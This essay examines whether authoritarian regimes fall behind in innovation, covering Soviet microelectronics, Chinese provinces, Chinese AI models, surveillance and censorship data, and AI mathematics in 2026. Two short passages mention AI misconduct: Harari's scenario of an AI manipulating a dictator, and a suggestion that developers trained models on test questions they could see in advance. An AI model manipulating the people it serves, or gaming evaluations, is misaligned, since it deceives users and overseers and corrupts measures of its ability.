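Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow devoted to microelectronics, was the Soviet Union's counterpart to Silicon Valley. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, by Malashevich and Malashevich, gives an insider account of its history. The minister for electronics, Alexander Shokin, wanted a national research centre and needed the approval of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In May 1962, he arranged for Khrushchev to visit a Leningrad laboratory that had built a tiny radio and a small computer. The official decree followed in August. Shokin won support much faster than Columbus found a patron. By the beginning of 1971, the centre had 12,800 employees.

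Its early results were good. In 1964 it produced a miniature radio that sold in France and Britain. Malashevich and Malashevich say that its designs were zero to three years behind the world's best from 1964 to 1980, and that it released a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1975, a year after the American company Intel.

The CIA's estimates are less favorable, putting the Soviet Union three to five years behind in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. The accounts differ partly because the CIA used the dates when customers first received products, while Malashevich and Malashevich largely describe what Zelenograd's engineers could design. One of the Malasheviches worked for a Zelenograd chip company, so he may also have been inclined to remember its successes. Both accounts describe mass production as much worse than design. Companies outside the communist world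 shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

Low output also held back quality. American manufacturers made chips in such huge numbers that they quickly learned which production steps were ruining chips. The Soviet Union had too few ordinary factories, so Zelenograd's experimental plants had to make chips in bulk and had less capacity for trying new processes. Malashevich and Malashevich date the growing lag to about 1980 and consider this use of the experimental plants one of its main causes.

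Zelenograd's engineers explored fairly well, but the system failed at scaling up, which bureaucracies are supposed to do best. This fits poorly with Frey's use of Zelenograd as an example of poor exploration. He could answer that chips changed too quickly to separate exploration from scaling up. Unlike a steel mill, which can use the same process for decades, a chip factory has to keep experimenting to stay current.

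Fast change also made copying a poor policy in electronics, though copying was sensible in many other industries. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Big Think's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, says that the Soviets succeeded in copying American chips but that copying left them behind. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so a country four to six years behind had chips with a quarter to an eighth as many transistors. If chips had improved by 0.6 percent a year, as Hoffman estimates for early modern European weapons, a six-year lag would have left a country's chips less than 4 percent behind.

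Engineers in Silicon Valley could also leave to start their own companies. In 1957 eight engineers left the laboratory of William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, because they disliked how he ran it. They founded Fairchild, and two of them later left to found Intel. Zelenograd's deputy director, Philip Staros, was an American engineer who had moved to the Eastern bloc. He wanted to run the centre but didn't get the job, and he was removed as deputy in 1964. Malashevich and Malashevich say he had neglected his duties, which may be true, but he couldn't start a competing company to test his own ideas.

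Western governments made the lag worse. Seventeen countries coordinated a ban on selling advanced technology to the Soviet Union, with a 250-page list of restrictions, so Soviet engineers had to develop nearly all their own materials and equipment. But the country also made poor use of some of the technology it did buy. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making a type of computer memory, and stopped making that type itself the same year. The factory could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity, because Soviet metals were not good enough.

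### Rockets and warheads

The Soviet Union nevertheless launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in 1961. It also matched the United States in powerful missiles and nuclear warheads, according to the Hoover Institution's (2021) summary of a talk by Miller.

These successes fit the theory better than they seem to. The Soviet government had a dangerous foreign rival, so it had strong reasons to notice bad weapons. It gave weapons designers the best materials and people, and military inspectors, unlike ordinary shoppers, could reject faulty work. Soviet leaders also let several design bureaus compete to build aircraft and missiles. This resembles Hoffman's tournament, in which rulers improve their weapons without sharing power at home.

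Competition between bureaus did not always help. The leading Soviet rocket designers quarrelled over engines and split the Moon programme between rival projects, and all four test launches of the Moon rocket failed.

The Soviet weapons programme could draw on the whole economy for a few urgent projects, but it could not make up for a weak electronics industry. Missile accuracy came to depend on small, powerful chips. American companies made these in great numbers for civilian customers, whose purchases helped pay for the next generation of chips. In the 1980s the United States deployed highly accurate weapons, and Miller says the Soviet Union had no response. In 1985 the CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important projects, but that other users would face shortages.

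### China's competing provinces

China was also a one-party state with central plans, but its provinces and counties ran many of their own enterprises and depended less on each other than Soviet provinces did. In the Soviet Union, a ministry in Moscow usually ran a whole industry, so a province could hardly try out a reform without disrupting factories elsewhere. After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, the Chinese party let provinces and counties experiment further while keeping control of who governed them. The economist Xu Chenggang calls this system "regionally decentralized authoritarianism".

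In 1978, for example, peasants in Anhui province secretly divided their collective's land among households. Local officials tolerated it, harvests rose, and within a few years the central government allowed it nationwide. Officials also tested foreign investment locally first, in special zones such as Shenzhen.

On paper, China therefore had both of the things Frey thinks a country needs, with exploration in the provinces and scaling by the centre.

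But the party judged all the governors, so their experiments were not fully independent. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–61, local officials competed to report impossible harvests because Mao rewarded enthusiasm. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions starved. Competition for a superior's approval works well only if the superior rewards the right thing and can check the results.

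Regional government was not enough to create new industries either. In 1957 Khrushchev replaced most Soviet industrial ministries with about a hundred regional councils, and many kept scarce supplies for themselves. His successors brought the ministries back in 1965. Chinese provinces in the 1980s could also attract private firms and foreign investors, but Soviet regions could not.

### Is the party ending this competition?

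Frey thinks that China's provincial experiments have declined under Xi Jinping. In his account, officials now compete to meet crude targets such as patent counts, and so fill the registries with nearly worthless patents. Licences, credit and contracts go to politically reliable companies. Most private companies now contain party organizations, and Chinese universities have cut back their work with American scientists. Science|Business adds that China's venture capital market has collapsed and that the country has produced fewer highly valued start-ups since 2021.

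China's recent industrial record is strong, although it should be losing ground in new technologies if Frey is right. The International Energy Agency estimated that Chinese factories built about 70 percent of the world's electric cars in 2024. Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, warns that China's dominance in manufacturing, together with AI, could create massive economic imbalances.

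Neither spending nor factory output is a good measure of frontier innovation. China is catching up with the United States in research spending, but Frey points out that the Soviet Union spent more on research than the United States and employed more scientists. China's dominance in electric cars could partly reflect scaling up technology invented elsewhere, since the lithium-ion battery came from laboratories in Britain, the United States and Japan. Chinese companies came up with many inventions of their own to make batteries far cheaper, but most of these improved an existing product.

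### How far behind are Chinese AI models?

AI allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can give models from different countries the same tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took models that anyone can download and run, and found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each one's score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The American company Anthropic had released a model at that level 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind proprietary models.

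Other measures show a larger gap:

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best proprietary models, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The best downloadable and proprietary models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Downloadable and proprietary models on public tests | 4–6 months |
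| *How far behind are open models?* | The same comparison on private tests | 8–10 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The gap is larger on private tests, which suggests that some developers have trained their models to do well on questions they could see in advance. All these figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap between Chinese and American laboratories could be larger, or smaller if Chinese companies have also kept their best models private.

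Even ten months is short compared with the Soviet lag in computers, but AI also improves much faster than chips did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) allows for this by looking at the length of the tasks models can complete. For the leading proprietary models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimates that downloadable models are 4.4 months behind, so the leaders can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, which is less than one doubling. Soviet microprocessors were two or three doublings behind.

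It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is an innovation penalty, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, as Western countries did to the Soviet Union. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Censorship doesn't seem to have caused a long delay. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the leading models.

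A short gap also does not prove that Chinese laboratories could lead. Researchers three months behind know which approaches have worked, and they can train a model on a better model's answers. But the Chinese company DeepSeek has published cheaper ways to train and run models, and researchers elsewhere have adopted them. Chinese laboratories therefore do more than copy, though nobody knows how fast they would advance without foreign rivals to learn from.

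### Police contracts and facial recognition

A ruler may also encourage innovation because it helps him stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *AI-tocracy*, using facial recognition in China. They combined records of local unrest with government contracts and AI firms' software registrations. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million contracts.

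After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. They later hired fewer officers and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology reduced unrest by using the weather, which can make protests more likely but can't be affected by police purchases. Weather that favoured protests led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of this software than where they had bought less. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference.

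They then followed firms that won a police contract in a place with recent unrest. Before the contract, these firms had been developing software at about the same pace as other firms. Two years after it, they had produced about ten more products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 percent, including some for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

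Beraja and colleagues think government data may be part of the reason. A firm that works for the police can learn from huge numbers of images and use what it learns in products for shops or banks. They also suggest that a government that depends on AI firms has more reason to leave their property alone.

The study is good evidence that political control and innovation can support each other in one industry. The number of registered products is a crude measure, like the patent counts Frey complains about, but the exports suggest that some of the products were useful. Beraja and colleagues accept that most of the products were small improvements, not major inventions, and they don't claim that repression is the main source of China's strength in AI.

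They see a parallel with Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where governments also paid for technology that made them stronger. If this explanation is right, the innovation penalty should be smallest in fields that strengthen the ruler and largest in fields that help people organize without him. Soviet strength in missiles and weakness in personal computers fit this prediction well. AI is a mixed case, because it can help both the police and the people they are watching.

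### Does China refute the theory?

China is strong evidence against the claim that a one-party state must fall far behind in advanced technology. It has stayed within months of the leaders in AI, even though the field moves quickly. The Soviet Union never got that close in computers.

A defender of the theory can reply that China's economy is much less fused than the Soviet one was. Miller says many of its advances have come from private companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which compete with each other and are based in several cities. An engineer who can't get a project approved at one of these companies can try another or start a new firm. The companies have some economic power of their own, though the party can take it away. In 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators and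 then disappeared from public view for months.

This reply is reasonable, but the theory becomes impossible to refute if its defenders credit every Chinese success to private firms and blame every failure on the party. Frey's claim about recentralization is more useful because it can be tested. If the party keeps tightening its control, China should fall further behind at the frontier, starting in the fields where the party interferes most.

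So far the evidence for a penalty in innovation is weak. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, after the Chinese government had cracked down on the country's technology companies. But a shortage of venture capital or a loss of foreign research partners may take years to affect finished products. The Soviet Union's best decade for productivity growth also came long after Stalin had removed most independent power.

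China's access to foreign knowledge makes it a poor test of Scheidel's argument, which is about an empire without serious rivals. In 2015, for example, researchers at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing invented a method for training much deeper neural networks, and it soon became standard in image recognition. Hume thought the sciences could be transplanted into a despotism, and modern China has done much more than receive them. But it has always been able to read foreign papers, hire people with foreign training and see what its rivals were building, which a single government ruling the whole world could not do.

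## Could AI give a central ruler the knowledge that planners lacked?

Soviet planners had trouble getting the truth from factory managers, who were worse off if they told it. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that planning would go wrong even if every manager were honest, because the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people and nobody ever has them all. His essay is still one of the best-known arguments for dividing economic power, but it would lose much of its force if AI could collect those facts and work out what to do with them.

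### Knowledge on the spot

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in what people know about their own time and place. A shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is standing idle this week. Hayek thought such knowledge was as useful as knowing a better technique, but it can go out of date within days. He also said it "cannot enter into statistics", because a statistician has to add together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be what matters. A table of a province's 400 lorries doesn't show that one is leaving tonight with room for six more crates.

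Even if all these facts reached the capital, somebody would have to work out what followed from them, and Hayek thought this was beyond "the span of the control of any one mind". Markets avoid this problem by using prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

By computing faster, AI could let a planner handle all the information he receives without giving him the facts that never reach him. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, so the planner would need new facts all the time.

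### Harari's reversal, and a reply

The best-known case for AI-assisted central control is *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018). He describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. In the twentieth century nobody could process all the information at the centre fast enough, which he thinks is one reason the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one. But machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled its records on a billion people would have better algorithms than a country with partial records on a million. If it also made everyone hand over their DNA and medical records, it could take a huge lead in medical research. Harari concludes that the desire to concentrate all information in one place, once the main handicap of authoritarian regimes, may become their "decisive advantage".

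DNA is a convenient example for Harari because fear of the government doesn't change a person's genes. But people can hide or lie about much of what a ruler needs to know. Harari focuses mainly on processing information and assumes the ruler already has it.

In a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari still thinks that replacing party officials with AI might make Soviet-style systems superior, but he adds that dictators have more to fear from their own AI. Roman emperors and Soviet premiers were always in danger of being overthrown or controlled by their subordinates, and a dictator would face the same danger from a powerful enough AI. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it would only need to manipulate "a single paranoid individual".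 A ruler who understood this might keep his AI weak and so lose some of the efficiency that Harari predicts.

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that he would still worry about who controlled AI even if it could do all the computing that markets do, which he called "a very big if". His example is the famine of the early 1930s, in which about five million Ukrainians died. Acemoglu says Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the deaths were not the result of a miscalculation.

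Acemoglu also reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as with using it. Nobody knows whether a breakfast café would attract enough customers on a particular street until someone opens one, so an AI has no record to collect beforehand. A planner could order a hundred trial cafés, but someone would have to think of the idea first. Acemoglu points out that companies in market economies, such as Google and Microsoft, also centralize information, and he thinks governments may have to regulate them to keep it dispersed.

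### When would central control pay?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a model of a business with a headquarters and several local managers. In one example, the business is a chain of cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance, so her reward depends on how well she can bargain afterwards. If she owns the café and its ovens, she can threaten to carry on alone, but if headquarters owns them, she can't make that threat and has less reason to make the effort. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés it owns, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

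The result depends on four quantities:

- λ, the coordination gain, is the number by which central coordination multiplies the value of a little extra effort. If λ is 1.5, the effort is worth 50 percent more.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could get without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.
- N is the number of cafés.
- K, processing capacity, is the number of cafés that headquarters can analyse and coordinate.

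If the cafés are alike, central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has ten cafés (N = 10) whose managers could get 20 percent of the value alone (α = 0.2). If headquarters can analyse only two cafés (K = 2), the threshold is about 6.2, so central control is justified only if coordination makes effort more than six times as valuable. If it can analyse all ten, the threshold is only about 1.24. By raising K, better AI would let much smaller gains from coordination justify central control.

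The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership could still be better below the threshold, for example if the work done at headquarters matters much more than the managers' work.

The threshold falls so steeply partly because of a harsh assumption. When headquarters owns a café but can't analyse it, the manager loses the whole reward that she would get from working with headquarters alone. A sensible headquarters might let such cafés carry on without coordination. Changing the assumption in this way gives a lower threshold when capacity is small:

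| Cafés headquarters can analyse (K) | Threshold for λ in the original model | Threshold if the other cafés carry on uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Extra capacity still favours the centre, but the change is much less dramatic.

All these figures hold only if headquarters can obtain the manager's local knowledge. If that knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is better however large λ is, because in the model an oven is worthless without someone who knows what to bake. If it can be transferred, processing capacity affects how large the coordination gain has to be for central ownership to be better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is changing both how much knowledge can be transferred and how much can be processed. It can learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts and recordings, and it can find patterns in sales data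 that no shopkeeper would notice.

AI can also move knowledge from the centre to local units. If software contains everything that a café chain's headquarters knows, an independent café can use that software without joining the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but they expect central control to prevail where the units depend heavily on each other.

### From cookie shops to whole economies

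Some firms took decisions away from local managers long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters staff decided what each store would stock. In American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Other studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite found that firms investing heavily in information technology grew larger.

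This is good evidence that managers centralize when computers make it easier, but it is weaker evidence about AI, and a large firm isn't necessarily centralized. In an early test in 2025, Anthropic let a model make the main decisions for a small online shop, and the shop failed to make a profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that favour local control. People were still better than machines at reading faces and handling rare cases with little data. A signal can take more than twenty minutes to travel to Mars and back, so a rover there has to make some of its own decisions, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. People may want a human judge or doctor even if an AI would do as well, and legislators can require one. Local decisions may also be better during periods of turbulence or innovation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking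 part of the economy as AI improves. That is plausible for the exceptions that depend on human skill, but better AI won't shorten signal delays.

A firm can also rely on market prices and competition, which a planned economy lacks. Walmart's headquarters can look up the price of a tonne of steel or an hour of a lorry driver's time, because other people's choices have already set it. If Walmart stocks the wrong things, its customers can go to another shop, and its managers will see the mistake in the sales figures. A government that ran every shop and factory would have to calculate what things are worth itself, and its customers would have nowhere else to go. Evidence that AI helps Walmart to plan is therefore only weak evidence that it could help a ministry to plan a whole economy.

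### Officials who lie

In the model, headquarters and the managers jointly choose who will own the cafés. Nobody fears arrest, and any knowledge that can be transferred arrives undistorted. A ruler, however, may prefer more control even when it makes the country poorer, and his officials have careers to protect. *Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese economic data, describes how a regime can judge local officials by economic statistics because auditing them all would be expensive. This gives the officials a reason to falsify the numbers.

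More computing power doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose every village harvests 100 tonnes, and honest reports are typically wrong by 20 tonnes in either direction. If the ruler averages a hundred reports, the errors mostly cancel, and the average will typically be wrong by only 2 tonnes. But if every official also adds 30 tonnes to please him, the average will be about 130 tonnes, even if he collects a million reports. He needs some other evidence to tell exaggeration from a good harvest.

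Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) apply this argument to AI in *Spirals of Delusion*. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities, who had good reasons to avoid the system, didn't use it. They punished the doctor who first reported the infection, and kept saying there were "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended.

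Farrell and colleagues also warn that machine learning can reinforce a regime's mistakes. If the police train a program on arrest records, it will direct them to the groups they already suspect. They will then make more arrests in those groups, and the new records will seem to prove the program right. This happens in democracies too, but there the people affected can protest with some chance of success. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, described the earlier article's claims as plausible rather than proven.

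### Can sensors replace the officials?

A ruler who distrusts his officials could try to do without their reports. Satellites can estimate the size of a harvest, and electricity meters can show whether a factory is running. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with two scholars of Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts says that machines might make a government less dependent on informants with their own motives.

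During the Great Leap Forward, when Chinese officials reported impossible harvests, a satellite could have shown that the grain wasn't there. But in July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, did warn him in a letter that the reports were exaggerated, and Mao removed him from office. Better measurements help a ruler who wants the truth, and they might well have saved lives by reaching Mao earlier, but a ruler can still refuse to believe them.

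Officials can also tamper with the systems that supply a central ruler's data. During the pandemic, every Chinese resident had a health code on their phone, and a red one could confine them to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their bank deposits (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken these bank customers for a health risk.

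Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that AI only masks the knowledge problem of authoritarian regimes, partly because searches for rare threats produce many false alarms. If a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will probably catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this goes too far, because a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million would produce about one false alarm. But they are right that more computing power doesn't guarantee such accuracy, especially when people change their behaviour to avoid the system.

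A small error rate also does less harm in economic planning than in finding dissidents, because wheat fields and running factories are common and easy to see. Sensors could correct many false reports about physical quantities, provided the centre controls the instruments. They are much less useful for knowledge that people have to volunteer. A camera can show that a machine is idle, but not that its operator has thought of a use for it. Hayek pointed out that such knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates, and a frightened operator may keep quiet.

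It is uncertain how much of the problem remains. Roberts raises a possibility, and Anastasopoulos and Lian give examples and arguments, but none of them measures whether surveillance has made official reports more accurate.

### When censorship starves the censor

Opinions are harder to measure than wheat, because measuring them can change what people say. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that by 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for human censors to monitor, and platforms such as WeChat and Weibo had adopted AI to find forbidden posts. According to *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian research institute ASPI, the Chinese Communist Party has created market mechanisms to encourage private companies to develop such tools.

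The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether repression makes these tools worse. Farrell explains that Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect sensitive content. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so their posts contain few examples of what they might write in a crisis. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, particularly during political crises. Training it on more censored posts hardly helped, but it improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who could write more freely.

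Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that authoritarian governments can use text from democracies to improve their tools of repression, while censored text and propaganda can influence AI that companies build in democracies. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang says that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve this problem.

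Yang's experiment is the most direct test of the argument, but it concerns a narrow task. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of foreign text, so it may recognize criticism that never appeared in its Weibo data. In that case the censor's problem would be smaller than the experiment suggests, although he would still be relying on people outside his control. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly with poor information about public opinion, so this problem doesn't mean the regime is about to fall. But the Party will have more trouble improving its policies if it doesn't know which ones people hate.

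### What do censored models get wrong?

A ruler who asks a language model about his country may get no answer or an inaccurate one. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused between 30 and 60 percent of the time, and the Western ones between 0 and 3 percent. The differences were smaller for less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models' general quality can't fully explain them.

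Censorship can also affect how a model reasons. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of ten on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored zero in both Chinese and English, while the older DeepSeek Chat had scored five in Chinese. R1's written reasoning included the official position that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A short test on one of China's most sensitive subjects is weak evidence of the models' general ability, but it suggests that better reasoning won't necessarily stop a model from following its political instructions.

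None of this has to mislead the ruler himself. Authoritarian governments already run opinion polls whose results only officials can read, and they could likewise keep an uncensored model for themselves. The text that the model learns from is a harder problem.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web pages that developers use to train language models. In that collection, 1.64 percent of the documents, more than 3 million, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the subject. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer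 who excluded those sites would still miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, a small American model. They trained one version on news articles that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three versions gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, that version gave more favourable answers in Chinese than the original model almost 80 percent of the time.

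Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, so the same number of articles would probably change a larger Chinese model less. But Waight and colleagues found that commercial American models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries where the state had more control of the media. This last result is only a correlation, though it is consistent with the experiment. A ruler who removed every rule against criticizing him could therefore still get answers that partly repeat his publicity department's claims.

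This hardly matters for many economic tasks, such as scheduling trains. In the interview with Truex, Jennifer Pan says that Chinese models perform very well in many fields because most of what people ask them has nothing to do with politics. But politics can come up unexpectedly. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall when Mao came up in the conversation, and the app deleted the whole chat, including the ticket information. Roberts found that DeepSeek sometimes refused to analyse Chinese legal documents or got them wrong.

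These are anecdotes, and Pan says nobody knows how common such failures are. They are probably more common where an honest answer would embarrass officials, as when a planner asks why a province is deep in debt or why a hospital has run out of medicine. If so, AI could make a regime much better at running its railways but leave it poorly informed about its own failures.

A regime can fill some of these gaps with text from countries where people write more freely, as Yang did with the posts from Twitter. This reminded one of Farrell's readers of an old joke in which communism conquers the world, but the Soviets leave Finland capitalist to find out what things cost.

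## Could AI supply the new ideas and corrections that fused regimes suppress?

A regime that borrows text from freer countries can also copy their inventions, but only after they appear. Soviet engineers copied American chips and stayed years behind. AI would remove the innovation penalty only if it could produce ideas that nobody had published anywhere, and do so in a country where few people dared to look for them.

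### A model trained in 1633

Frey doubts that language models can supply new ideas and corrections, because they learn from what people have already written. He argues that a model trained in 1633, the year the Inquisition condemned Galileo, would have supported an Earth-centred universe, and that one trained on nineteenth-century literature would have ruled out human flight. The Vatican Observatory quotes two management scholars, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who make the same argument and add that a model from Galileo's time would have given more weight to Tycho Brahe's astrology than to Galileo's astronomy.

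This is true of a model that only learns to imitate text. But developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, and reward the right answer however unpopular it is. Suppose the model of 1633 had been rewarded for predicting where the planets would appear. It would have learned to rely on Johannes Kepler's tables, which assumed that the planets orbit the Sun and correctly predicted that Mercury would cross the Sun's face on 7 November 1631.

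Even then, it could not have shown that the Earth moves. Kepler's predictions work just as well if the Sun circles the Earth and takes the other planets with it. The first direct evidence came in the 1720s, when the English astronomer James Bradley measured tiny yearly shifts in the positions of stars, which nobody could have worked out from the books of 1633.

Frey also cites ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. He writes that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored about 5 percent, while programs that searched for rules scored over 20 percent. These figures were out of date when he published them in September 2025, because OpenAI's o3 model had scored 76 percent on the original puzzles in December 2024. ARC's designers have since made harder tests. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that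 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on ARC's public set with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. When the software kept this reasoning and summarized older moves, the score rose to 38.3 percent.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is much better evidence against Frey than any puzzle score. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed that it was valid.

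The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people valued the problem partly because a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant fields. The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell how many new ideas it contains. It also confirmed what nearly all of them already believed, so it isn't a direct answer to the argument about 1633.

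Other results do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, which many specialists had expected to be true. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the results. A model that only repeated the majority view would not have searched for counterexamples.

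The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, it fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failures cost as much as successes, all the attempts together cost at most about $4 million, which almost any government could afford.

Checking the results also takes little effort, though people are still needed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because of a sign error in one of them. Even a computer-checked proof may prove something other than what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as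 a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. About 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

A dictatorship could do all of this just as well as a democracy could. A proof checker works the same way whoever is in power, and the Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians.

Still, the discoveries of 2026 were made in a competitive world. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and set a new internal model to work on the rest. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof and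 later announced a stronger result.

The episode also led to a dispute about credit. Axios says the central question is whether researchers can safely use a laboratory's tools for unpublished work. Mathematicians who distrust one company can use another's model. If a government owned the only model, it could read everyone's half-finished ideas, and a scholar who wanted credit for a discovery might prefer not to share it with the model.

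### Research without an answer key

People had posed the 4,000 problems before any model tried them. Most research also requires choosing the question, and AI did much worse at that in 2026.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers that nobody outside the projects had seen. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors scored the results two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

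The two agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and noticed many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

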